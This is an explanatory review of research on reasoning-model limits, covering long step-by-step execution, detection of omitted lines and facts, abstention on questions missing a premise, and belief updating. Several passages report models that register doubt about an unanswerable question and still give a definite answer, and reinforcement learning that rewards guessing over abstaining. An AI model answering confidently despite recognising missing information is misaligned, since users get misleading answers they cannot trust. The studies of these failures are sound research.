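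Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using published records of failed attempts by AI agents. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). In one shopping task, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because the researchers had to judge from descriptions whether an earlier mistake had caused the later ones. An agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one.

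### How many steps in one response?

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues named all the words at once and asked for the total. They found the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without thinking or step-by-step reasoning, no model managed more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. The strongest models of 2025 handled much longer lists. The last column is calculated from the 80% threshold, assuming a constant error rate.

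| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

The researchers tested these models on only 20 to 50 examples because of the cost. The difference between Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 could easily be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for GPT-5's fivefold lead.

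A list of 2,176 words may not require 2,176 sequential steps, however. Numbers can be added in any order, so a computer can add several groups at the same time and then combine the results. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could in theory learn to do this internally, without writing out each step. A model could also count how often each word occurs, multiply each count by the word's value and add up the products. The dictionary has only 100 words, so each one appears about 22 times in the longest list, and there would be only 100 products to add.

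To rule out the parallel method, the researchers had the models multiply 2 × 2 matrices (small grids of numbers) instead of adding numbers. Order matters in matrix multiplication, and mathematicians generally believe that a long chain of such products cannot be compressed the way a sum can. The models could not multiply even two matrices without thinking, but they managed considerably more with it. Reasoning models can therefore execute steps that depend on one another, but the figure of 2,176 applies only to sums.

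### Longer algorithms

Unlike a sum, which repeats one simple operation, most real algorithms involve decisions, loops and stored data. In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) used programming problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They ran a known solution to each problem and counted how many lines of code it executed. They sorted the problems into three levels and tested 14 models, four of which appear here.

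| Level | Lines executed | Median | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 10,000 | 1,197 | 84.2% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 30,683 | 48.3% | 36.6% | 29.1% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 100,000 to 1 million | 183,628 | 27.8% | 22.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |

GPT-5's accuracy at the highest level is low, but still higher than a model could reach by executing every line. Ding and colleagues estimate that executing a line takes at least 10 tokens, so even the shortest Level 3 problem would need about a million tokens. Qwen3-8B, with room for only 32,000 tokens, still answered 8.5% of these problems correctly. It must have guessed those answers or found a much shorter way to reach them.

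The rate of decline also suggests that models take shortcuts. If GPT-5 executed every line with a constant error rate, its 84.2% on Level 1 would imply about 1% on Level 2, based on median line counts, but it scored 48.3%. Ding and colleagues find that accuracy falls by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in lines, much more slowly than it would if errors compounded. The benchmark is therefore useful for testing whether models can solve long computational problems, but it doesn't measure how many steps they can execute.

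To try to remove problems with easy shortcuts, the researchers generated five Level 3 examples of each candidate problem and dropped the problem if either GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved all five. The remaining problems are harder for those two models in particular, so their scores understate how they would do on an unfiltered set.

At its high effort setting, GPT-5 improved slightly, by 2.4, 1.5 and 5.8 points on the three levels. Quadrupling Qwen3-8B's length limit changed its accuracy by no more than 0.3 points, so the limit did not explain its errors.

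### Putting steps in order

A model may also have to work out the order of a procedure's steps before anyone can carry it out. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,885 sets of instructions from the how-to website wikiHow. In one test, the model has to restore the original order of shuffled steps. The results include GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than the others in this section, but the test measures planning rather than execution.

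GPT-5.6 Sol did best, putting 63.0% of procedures in exactly the original order. It correctly ordered 86.8% of those with two steps and 33.1% of those with nine or more. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score by only one point.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem. Often it doesn't matter whether a cook measures the flour or the sugar first, but the test accepts only one order. That order may itself be unreliable, since human reviewers judged only 81.5% of a sample of the prepared procedures to be correct. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote complete instructions itself, an automated judge found no serious fault in 92.1% of them. The judge agreed with human reviewers about 82% of the time, so this figure is approximate, but it suggests that many of the orders marked wrong would work.

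### Why can a model add 2,000 numbers but fail a 255-move puzzle?

The 2,176-step figure is for GPT-5, a different model that came out in August 2025, after the Apple experiments. DeepSeek-R1 took both tests, so it is a better basis for comparison. It could add over 100 numbers with 80% accuracy, or at most about one error in 450 steps. It solved 18.2% of eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, or about one error in 150 moves. The puzzle has more than twice as many steps as that list of numbers, and R1 made errors at least three times as often per step. These two differences are enough to explain its lower accuracy on eight-disk puzzles without assuming a separate loss of reasoning ability.

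Several features of the Tower of Hanoi could make each move harder than a step in a running sum. The model has to keep track of every disk's position instead of a single number, and Sinha and colleagues' tests suggest that models are weakest at tracking the current state. The model also has to work out which move comes next from the recursive algorithm, whereas the prompt for a running sum specifies the item for each step.

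The two tests also score mistakes differently. For a sum, only the final total counts, so a model can notice an error in its working and fix it before answering. For the puzzle, the answer is the whole list of moves, so a model can check a draft in its working but must then write out all 255 moves again without an error.

If GPT-5 also makes three times as many errors per step in the Tower of Hanoi as in a sum, a rough prediction is that it will solve about 92% of eight-disk puzzles, 73% of ten-disk puzzles and 28% of twelve-disk puzzles. If its accuracy collapsed with far fewer disks, that would be evidence that large puzzles cause a problem beyond the accumulation of small errors.

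Execution errors don't explain all the puzzle failures, however. Most of the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, although they could carry out far more steps in other puzzles. The researchers did not repeat that puzzle with a solution method in the prompt, so it is unclear whether the models couldn't find the right moves or misapplied the rules while checking them.

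## Do reasoning models notice when information is missing?

Reasoning models often fail to notice missing information, and when they do notice, they may answer as if nothing were missing. Researchers have tested this with two tasks. In the first, the model gets a complete document and a shortened copy, and must list what the copy leaves out. Models fail to find gaps in this task. In the second, the model must recognize from a question alone that it lacks a necessary fact. Models often notice this but give a definite answer anyway.

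### Finding what a copy leaves out

The main test of the first task dates from June 2025. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models both versions of a document and asked for a list of the missing lines. The 4,302 documents are of three kinds:

- Poems, cut to between 100 and 1,000 lines. The prompt presents the copy as a student's recitation and asks which lines the student missed.
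- Number sequences, such as 117, 121, 125, 129, with one number per line. Some sequences rise, some fall and some are in random order.
- Code changes from GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Each has 10 to 200 added or deleted lines.

Each copy is missing about one line in ten, and the two versions together average 5,000 tokens. The task requires no interpretation, and a short program would solve it by comparing the versions line by line.

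The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed lines that really are missing) with recall (the share of missing lines that the model lists):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 10 lines are missing and a model lists 8 of them, plus 4 lines that are still in the copy. Its precision is 8/12, or 67%, its recall is 80%, and its F1 is about 73%. Recall alone would be a poor measure, because a model could score 100% by copying out the whole original. If one line in ten were missing, that model's precision would be 10% and its F1 only 18%.

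Seven of the results show the range:

| Model | Average | Code changes | Poems | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 71.2% | 30.9% | 87.3% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 69.6% | 40.0% | 72.7% | 96.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 35.7% | 73.5% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 26.2% | 79.3% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 60.7% | 38.9% | 65.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 39.4% | 38.4% | 48.1% |
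| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.4% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 29.5% |

No model scored above 40% on code changes. Thinking raised the average score of Gemini and Claude by about 5 points, a relative gain of 7.9%. It used roughly 8,000 extra tokens per document, more than the two versions of the document combined. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models copy out the original in their reasoning to compare it with the other version. Reasoning models did not always do better, since DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than GPT-4o.

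A model could do the task by checking each line of the original against the copy, and unlike in the Tower of Hanoi, an error on one line would not affect the others. If a model misjudged 1% of the lines, it would still score about 95%. Claude's score of about 73% on poems corresponds to misjudging roughly 7% of the lines. That is a far higher error rate than the best reasoning models of 2025 had when adding long lists of numbers. So either it is hard for a model to tell whether a single line is missing, or the models don't check every line.

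### Omissions and insertions

Fu and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, inserting lines from a Harry Potter dataset into poems and code changes and asking three models to list the additions. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. They scored about 57 points lower on average on omissions from the same kinds of document.

A line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem, so a model could spot it without comparing the two versions. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fairer by inserting lines that suited the document, such as invented clauses in legal contracts. The three models they tested, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, still found nearly all the insertions in code changes, but their scores for finding omissions were far from perfect. Omissions therefore seem harder to find than insertions even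 when the insertions fit the document.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of missing lines between zero and a half, and found that models scored lower on documents with fewer omissions. This second finding needs more caution. The researchers suggest that when many lines are missing, several often come from the same passage, so a model that has found the first of them can keep copying the original.

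The way F1 is calculated probably explains part of this. If a model finds 80% of the lines missing from a 100-line document and wrongly lists 5% of the others, its F1 is 86% when 50 lines are missing, 71% when 10 are missing and 24% when only one is, even though it judges lines equally well in all three cases. The low scores still matter in practice, because someone checking a 100-line contract for a single dropped clause would get about five false alarms.

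The position of the instructions also affected scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1% when the instructions came after the two documents instead of before them.

### How do newer models do?

The official leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 models in June 2026. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about making evaluations reproducible, reports the one repeat with a slightly newer model, an automated re-run with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, so it had practically solved two of the three kinds of document.

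Code changes remained hard. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 44.7% when the evaluation code came directly from the original paper and 23.4% when it came from a structured description of the task. The first full run also produced much lower overall scores than the final one. Because scores varied this much between set-ups, a difference of a few points between two models means little.

Tong and colleagues tested the newest models with results on this task. Thinking consistently helped GPT-5.2 find omissions in contracts, but in most conditions it made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also put stray spaces inside words, as text recognition software sometimes does with scanned pages. Scores were lowest with a moderate number of stray spaces and partly recovered when there was a space after every letter. A clean digital copy is therefore better than a scan for this kind of check.

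### Is attention the cause?

Fu and colleagues propose that the weakness comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. For each token it processes, the model computes a query, compares it with a key for every earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. A query can match the keys of a line inserted into the copy, but a deleted line has no keys in the copy to match.

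To test this, the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder, the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. Across three models and both placeholders, scores rose by an average of 35.7% in relative terms, or about 16 points. With the worded placeholder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, well above its score with thinking.

This improvement is consistent with the attention explanation, but also with others. A placeholder also shows how many lines are missing and where, so the model only has to look up what the original says at each marked place instead of checking every line of a poem. That would make the task easier for a person too. Even with the gaps marked, Claude scored 64.9% on code changes, so the lack of a visible marker can't be the only cause of the errors.

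There is also some evidence that attention can detect that something is missing. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes features inside a model that become less active when a particular word, such as "twitter", appears in the text, so high activity implies that the word is absent. Detecting an absent word is much simpler than noticing that a line in one document is missing from another. Claude 4 Sonnet's scores on poems are stronger evidence. The model presumably relies on attention too, so the difficulty is unlikely to be a fixed limit of the design.

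*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on attention. A reviewer can check a wrong item on a list directly, but has to work out the whole list again to find a missing one. When the researchers planted errors in answer keys, models caught additions six to seven times as often as omissions. The ratio is smaller after allowing for false alarms on correct keys, since detection was 30 points above the false-alarm rate for additions and 9 points above it for omissions.

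The same researchers gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Without reasoning, models were much better at judging one word at a time than at picking out all the words that fit. Turning on reasoning shrank GPT-5.1's gap from 26 points to 1. That fits the idea that models can judge each word but don't check every word unless they have room to reason.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by showing a model one line of the original at a time and asking whether the copy contains it. The model should still fail if attention can't register absence, but should do well if the problem is covering the whole document.

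### Missing facts in medical notes

A similar experiment used medical notes, with facts in place of lines. Some doctors use AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation, and a second model, called a judge, can check the note against the transcript. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct version and a version containing one error. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

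The researchers tried eight designs for the judge and measured how reliably each gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. When given a single note, as it would be in a clinic, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes. Rewording the prompt and combining several judgments by vote did not solve the problem.

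The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. Doing this in a single prompt caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones. A version with a separate check for each fact caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Listing the facts accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the yes-or-no checks accounted for the rest.

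These results support Chen and colleagues' explanation, because the judges improved once they had specific items to look for. But the improved methods still missed most omissions, and they failed when the note mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors. If omissions were harder simply because the reviewer has to reconstruct the list, doctors should have caught fewer of them. The lead author is affiliated with Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, so an independent replication would be useful.

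### Questions that lack a necessary fact

In the second task, the model has nothing to compare the question with. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) built four sets of unanswerable questions. They removed one number from each of 582 school word problems and one condition from each of 58 competition problems. They paired 300 simple stories with questions from other stories, such as a story about cookies followed by a question about pencils. They also wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"

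A response counted as abstention if it identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for the information. On the school problems, most reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as they did on the complete versions, and most abstained less often than ordinary models:

| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, incomplete question | Abstention on incomplete questions |
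|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both non-reasoning models, missed about half of the gaps. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did best, so long reasoning doesn't necessarily make models worse at abstaining.

Models abstained far more often when the gap was obvious. Most noticed the mismatched stories, with abstention rates of 99.0% for o1 and 84.3% for DeepSeek-R1. On the competition problems, the rates were 30.8% for o1, 15.4% for GPT-4o and 3.8% for DeepSeek-R1. A solver may have to get quite far into such a problem before seeing that a condition is missing.

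### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

The models' reasoning traces often include doubts about whether the question can be answered. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o read the traces step by step and mark any such doubt. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt on 95.5% of the incomplete school problems, on average at about the second step. It then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user might have meant. When asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

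A passing doubt is weaker than a conclusion that information is missing, and reasoning models also express doubts about complete questions, though much less often. DeepSeek-R1 used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response on incomplete problems and about 4 times on complete ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but do not include this in their answers.

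The models write most when there is nothing to find, which is the opposite of an effort collapse. This fits the long failed attempts that other researchers saw on visual puzzles and unsolved mathematics problems.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack context or are unclear about what the user wants. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern recent events or have no known answer. In one example, the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight.

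To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often than the ordinary models. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy.

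Two pairs are a small sample, and both reasoning models learned from examples of other models' reasoning. A third comparison tests the effect of reinforcement learning more directly. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published a copy of the model from each stage of training. The model got worse at abstaining after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program could check.

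This is to be expected when the accuracy reward goes only to correct answers. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "this can't be answered" earns nothing. Kirichenko and colleagues also suspect that the reward pushes models towards definite answers.

Fan and colleagues tried to show that one model can learn another's habit of writing at length instead of abstaining. They trained a small non-reasoning model on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables, and it then wrote more and abstained less on school problems. But DeepSeek-R1 had abstained on only 6% of those formulas, so the small model mostly learned to answer unanswerable questions. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning in general.

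Longer thinking didn't help either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's working from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. The researchers forced a final answer when the working reached the limit, which could discourage abstention, but if that explained the result, abstention should have been worst at the shortest limit. Results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

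A small Llama model classified which responses were abstentions, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a large drop but not to rank models with similar scores.

### Remedies and results from 2026

Abstention is easier to improve than the detection of omissions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that both kinds of model abstained more often when a system prompt (standing instructions from the deployer) described when to abstain, with no significant increase in unnecessary abstention. They doubt that the prompt fixes how the models reason about uncertainty, but it may still be enough for a deployer's purposes.

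Training can help too. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that includes questions with missing premises. To see whether this harmed ordinary problem-solving, the researchers tested the models on 450 hard, answerable mathematics problems. After the training, the models solved slightly more of these problems within eight attempts, and their responses were shorter, with less unproductive hesitation. This makes it less likely that models must overlook missing premises in order to reason well.

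The scores available for newer commercial models are tentative. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, gives figures from May 2026 for unanswerable mathematics problems on its page *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*. GPT-5.2 abstained on 67.9% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each abstained on 62.3%. None of the three abstained on a question that had an answer. The percentages match 36 and 33 out of 53 questions, so the difference between the models could easily be chance. If the figures are right, these models answered about a third of the questions that they should have queried. A limited search found no results on either task for the flagship models of autumn 2026.

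### Do the two failures share a cause?

Overlooking a deleted line and answering a question that lacks a premise are probably, for the most part, different failures. Fu and colleagues speculate that a weak grasp of what is absent causes many kinds of error, but DeepSeek-R1 usually suspected that a premise was missing and answered anyway. Models that overlook a deleted line leave it off their list of what is missing. The remedies also differ. Marked gaps and item-by-item checks make omissions easier to find, while instructions and changes in training can affect whether a model declines to answer.

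The two tests also rank individual models differently. On the document task, o3-mini scored 60.7% and GPT-4o scored 42.0%. On the incomplete school problems, o3-mini abstained about half as often as GPT-4o, at 23.7% against 46.9%. DeepSeek-R1 did badly on both. Three models are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and running both tests on more models could help.

On harder questions, a model may sometimes fail to abstain because it didn't notice that something was missing. To notice that a competition problem lacks a condition, the model has to work out which conditions a solution needs and check that each is there. This is similar to listing facts and looking for each one in a medical note.

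### When is an assumption better than abstention?

A model that asked about every missing detail would be tiresome to use. If someone asks how long a 300 km motorway drive takes, "about three hours at 100 km/h" is more useful than asking for the car's speed. The assumption is probably roughly right, the user can see it, and a mistake would do little harm. None of this is true of the dog's medicine. Dogs vary greatly in weight, the dose depends directly on it, and the owner can supply the figure in seconds.

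*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts responses to incomplete problems into five types: making up the missing fact without saying so, stating an assumption, abstaining, giving an answer that depends on the missing fact, and asking for it. Its scoring ranks the last two above abstaining.

When a maths problem omits a quantity, a conditional answer is often the best choice. Suppose a runner does 60-metre sprints in three sessions a week, and the question asks for the weekly distance without giving the number of sprints per session. The model can reply that the distance is 180 metres times the number of sprints per session, which shows the user what is missing and completes the rest of the calculation.

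Abstention scores don't always give credit when a model states a reasonable assumption and then answers. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and partial answers as abstention, but Fan and colleagues require the model to decline or to ask, so their scores could leave out some useful responses. Answering 2 to "What is the value of a?" is still a failure, because the question doesn't define a.

Asking is also less practical when nobody is there to reply, for instance when an agent works through a long task overnight. It may then be better for the agent to state an assumption and continue than to stop and wait, provided that it can undo the resulting work if the user corrects the assumption in the morning. When a task always needs a certain fact, such as an animal's weight in a dosing tool, a required field in the form removes the need to ask or assume.

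## Do reasoning models drop a hypothesis when the evidence contradicts it?

Reasoning models often keep a hypothesis that the evidence contradicts, though this varies greatly with the model and the kind of evidence. In a test with invented facts, when an update overturned GPT-5-mini's conclusion, the model gave the right answer only about one time in five. Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on handled such updates almost as well as updates that supported its conclusion. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged real results from biology, they changed their estimates too much.

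A model may never look for evidence that could prove its hypothesis wrong, or it may have that evidence and still not change its conclusion.

### How far should a belief move?

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the standard. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. After new evidence,

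new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false).

If a model assigns a hypothesis a probability of 80% and the new evidence is four times more likely if the hypothesis is false, the odds should fall from 4:1 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%. The table gives the correct probability for evidence of different strengths.

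| Belief before | Evidence 2 times likelier if false | 4 times likelier | 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 83% |

A model can be right to keep favouring its hypothesis after seeing contrary evidence. If it had good reason to be 99% sure, it should remain fairly confident even after strong evidence against the hypothesis.

It is also reasonable to revise a belief less when the source is unreliable. Suppose a test comes out negative 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 80% of the time if it is false. A reliable negative result is then four times as likely if the hypothesis is false, as in the example above. But if half of all reports are guesses, equally likely to say positive or negative, the probability of a negative report is 35% if the hypothesis is true and 65% if it is false, so a belief of 80% should fall only to 68%.

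For most everyday evidence, nobody knows these probabilities. Researchers therefore either use new evidence that settles the question, or collect many stated probabilities and check them against what turned out to be true.

### Updates that settle the question

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested models in conversations that reveal facts one at a time, including general rules with exceptions. For example, birds normally fly, so it is reasonable to conclude that a certain bird flies until you learn that it is a penguin.

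The researchers used invented words such as "kitylu" and "atool" to stop models from answering from memory. For example, a conversation might state that kitylus are normally atool and that Bim is a kitylu, so the model should conclude that Bim is atool. If the conversation then adds that Bim is a deraw, a kind of kitylu that is never atool, the model should now conclude that Bim is not atool.

After each update, the model had to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the conclusion held. The test set has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions in total, and a program works out the correct answers. Some updates are irrelevant, and some come from a source that ranks below an earlier one, so a model also has to recognise when not to change its answer.

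The measure of confirmation bias is the model's accuracy after updates that support the conclusion minus its accuracy after updates that overturn it, counting only turns where the model's previous answer was yes. The table gives this difference in percentage points for conversations about default rules, as in the example, and about inheritance, where a property passes down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks it.

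| Model | Gap, default rules | Gap, inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini (reasoning) | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 1 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |

Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models, one of them both with and without thinking, on two types of conversation, which makes 20 combinations. They could calculate their statistical test for 19 of these, and the gap was significant in 17. This count makes the problem look more uniform than it is, because with at least 9,000 classified turns per model, even tiny differences become significant. One of the 17 is Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose gap on default rules was below one point.

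"Confirmation bias" may also be the wrong name for some of the gaps. A model that always repeated its last answer, or always said "yes", would have a gap of 100 points, because "yes" stays correct after supporting updates and becomes wrong after contradicting ones. The gap shows that a model fails to revise, but not whether it prefers confirming evidence or just sticks with its earlier answer. Distinguishing the two would also require results on how models respond to supporting evidence after they have said "no".

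### Recognising that evidence counts against a conclusion

On default rules, the models also had to say whether each update strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the overturning updates as weakening, but on the same turns it answered only 20.3% of the questions about the conclusion itself correctly. After supporting updates, it answered about 87% of such questions correctly.

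This resembles how DeepSeek-R1 handled unanswerable questions, where it usually expressed doubt and then answered anyway. Sadhu and colleagues similarly interpret their result as a failure to act on something the model had recognised. That interpretation depends on how stable the recognition is, and in several open models it wasn't stable. Qwen3-32B without thinking labelled 80.3% of the overturning updates correctly when the question about the conclusion came first, but only 41.4% when it came second. If the model had consistently recognised that the evidence counted against its conclusion, the order of the questions should matter much less.

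When the correct answer changed during a conversation, GPT-5-mini kept its initial answer throughout in only 2% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1 and 48% for Qwen3-32B without thinking. GPT-5-mini would probably give the wrong answer if a user asked only once, straight after the decisive fact, but it would usually change its answer at some stage if the user kept adding facts.

### Evidence that is only suggestive

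*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) tests how models weigh real results from cancer drug experiments, gene-editing experiments and studies of human genetics. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model is shown up to 16 results from related experiments, such as the same drug in different cells, but not the experiment that tested the hypothesis. Most of this evidence doesn't settle the question, and the model states how likely the hypothesis is as the number of results grows.

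On average, every model raised its stated probability after supporting results, lowered it after contradicting results, and changed it little after inconclusive ones. This is a better result than DERELAB's, and the models include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, which are much newer than most models tested for these weaknesses.

However, the models' updates were too large. The researchers expressed each update as a change in the logarithm of the odds and compared it with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. This comparison gives a slope, which is 1 if the updates are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B without thinking, and both commercial models had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89.

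A slope of 0.13 means the model severely overreacts to results. If a result moves its probability from 50% to 91%, the model has multiplied the odds by ten. The outcomes justify multiplying them by only 10^0.13, or about 1.35, which would move the probability to 57%.

Part of this could be noise, because random jumps in a model's stated probability count as updates that the outcomes don't justify, which lowers the slope. But the models also gave too much weight to particular kinds of result. In the drug experiments, for instance, Claude Opus 5 relied more on broad summaries of a drug's effects across all genes than on more specific measurements that experts considered more relevant.

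Both commercial models ranked hypotheses reasonably well. Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol would rate the true one higher about 74% of the time and Claude Opus 5 about 75%. But their probabilities were no more accurate, by the usual scoring method, than answering 50% every time. A researcher could therefore use these models to rank hypotheses, but couldn't rely on the probabilities they give.

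The overreaction in this study and the underreaction in DERELAB could have the same cause. A model might respond to whether evidence is for or against a hypothesis but not enough to how strong the evidence is. It would then adjust its view too little when a fact settles the question and too much when the evidence is weak. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and very different tasks. A better test would give the same model facts that range from barely relevant to decisive.

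Training can largely correct the size of the updates. Igoe and colleagues retrained the open Qwen model with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. A model gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true degree of belief. The slope for the version that answers without thinking rose from 0.13 to 0.89, the only slope statistically compatible with the ideal value of 1. All the tests cover structured biological data, so it isn't clear whether the improvement would carry over to ordinary conversation.

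### Looking for evidence against a guess

An agent that investigates a problem has to choose its own tests, and poorly chosen tests can leave a mistake undetected indefinitely. The psychologist Peter Wason published the standard experiment on this in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples.

Many people guess "even numbers that go up by two" and try 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, which seems to confirm the guess, but 8, 10, 12 also fits the hidden rule, which is any three increasing numbers. Trying a triple that breaks the guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3, would have exposed the mistake. Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement, though 21 found it eventually.

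The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that testing examples that fit a guess works when the guess is too broad. If someone guesses "any increasing numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers that go up by two", then 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes it. When the guess is too narrow, every example that fits it gets a yes, so only an example outside the guess can refute it.

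In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) built 100 games that encourage narrow guesses. In one, the player sees three vertebrates (a bat, a bird and a small primate), but the hidden rule is "animals". The player has up to 20 turns to find the rule. On each turn, it states a hypothesis and proposes three more items.

Larger reasoning models did best. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%, while the best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%. Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-nano (12%) and Qwen3.5-9B (21%), did worse than every model without reasoning, so reasoning at length doesn't make up for a weak model.

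The successful models also used a smaller share of their tests on examples meant to fit their current hypothesis. These made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. Across the 12 models, those with a higher share of such tests tended to solve fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

Each model also refereed its own games, so a weak model might have lost because it gave itself wrong feedback. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a person check a sample of the feedback and found that errors in it had no clear effect on success. For example, GLM-5 and GPT-5-nano were about equally reliable as referees, but GLM-5 solved 58% of its games and GPT-5-nano solved 12%.

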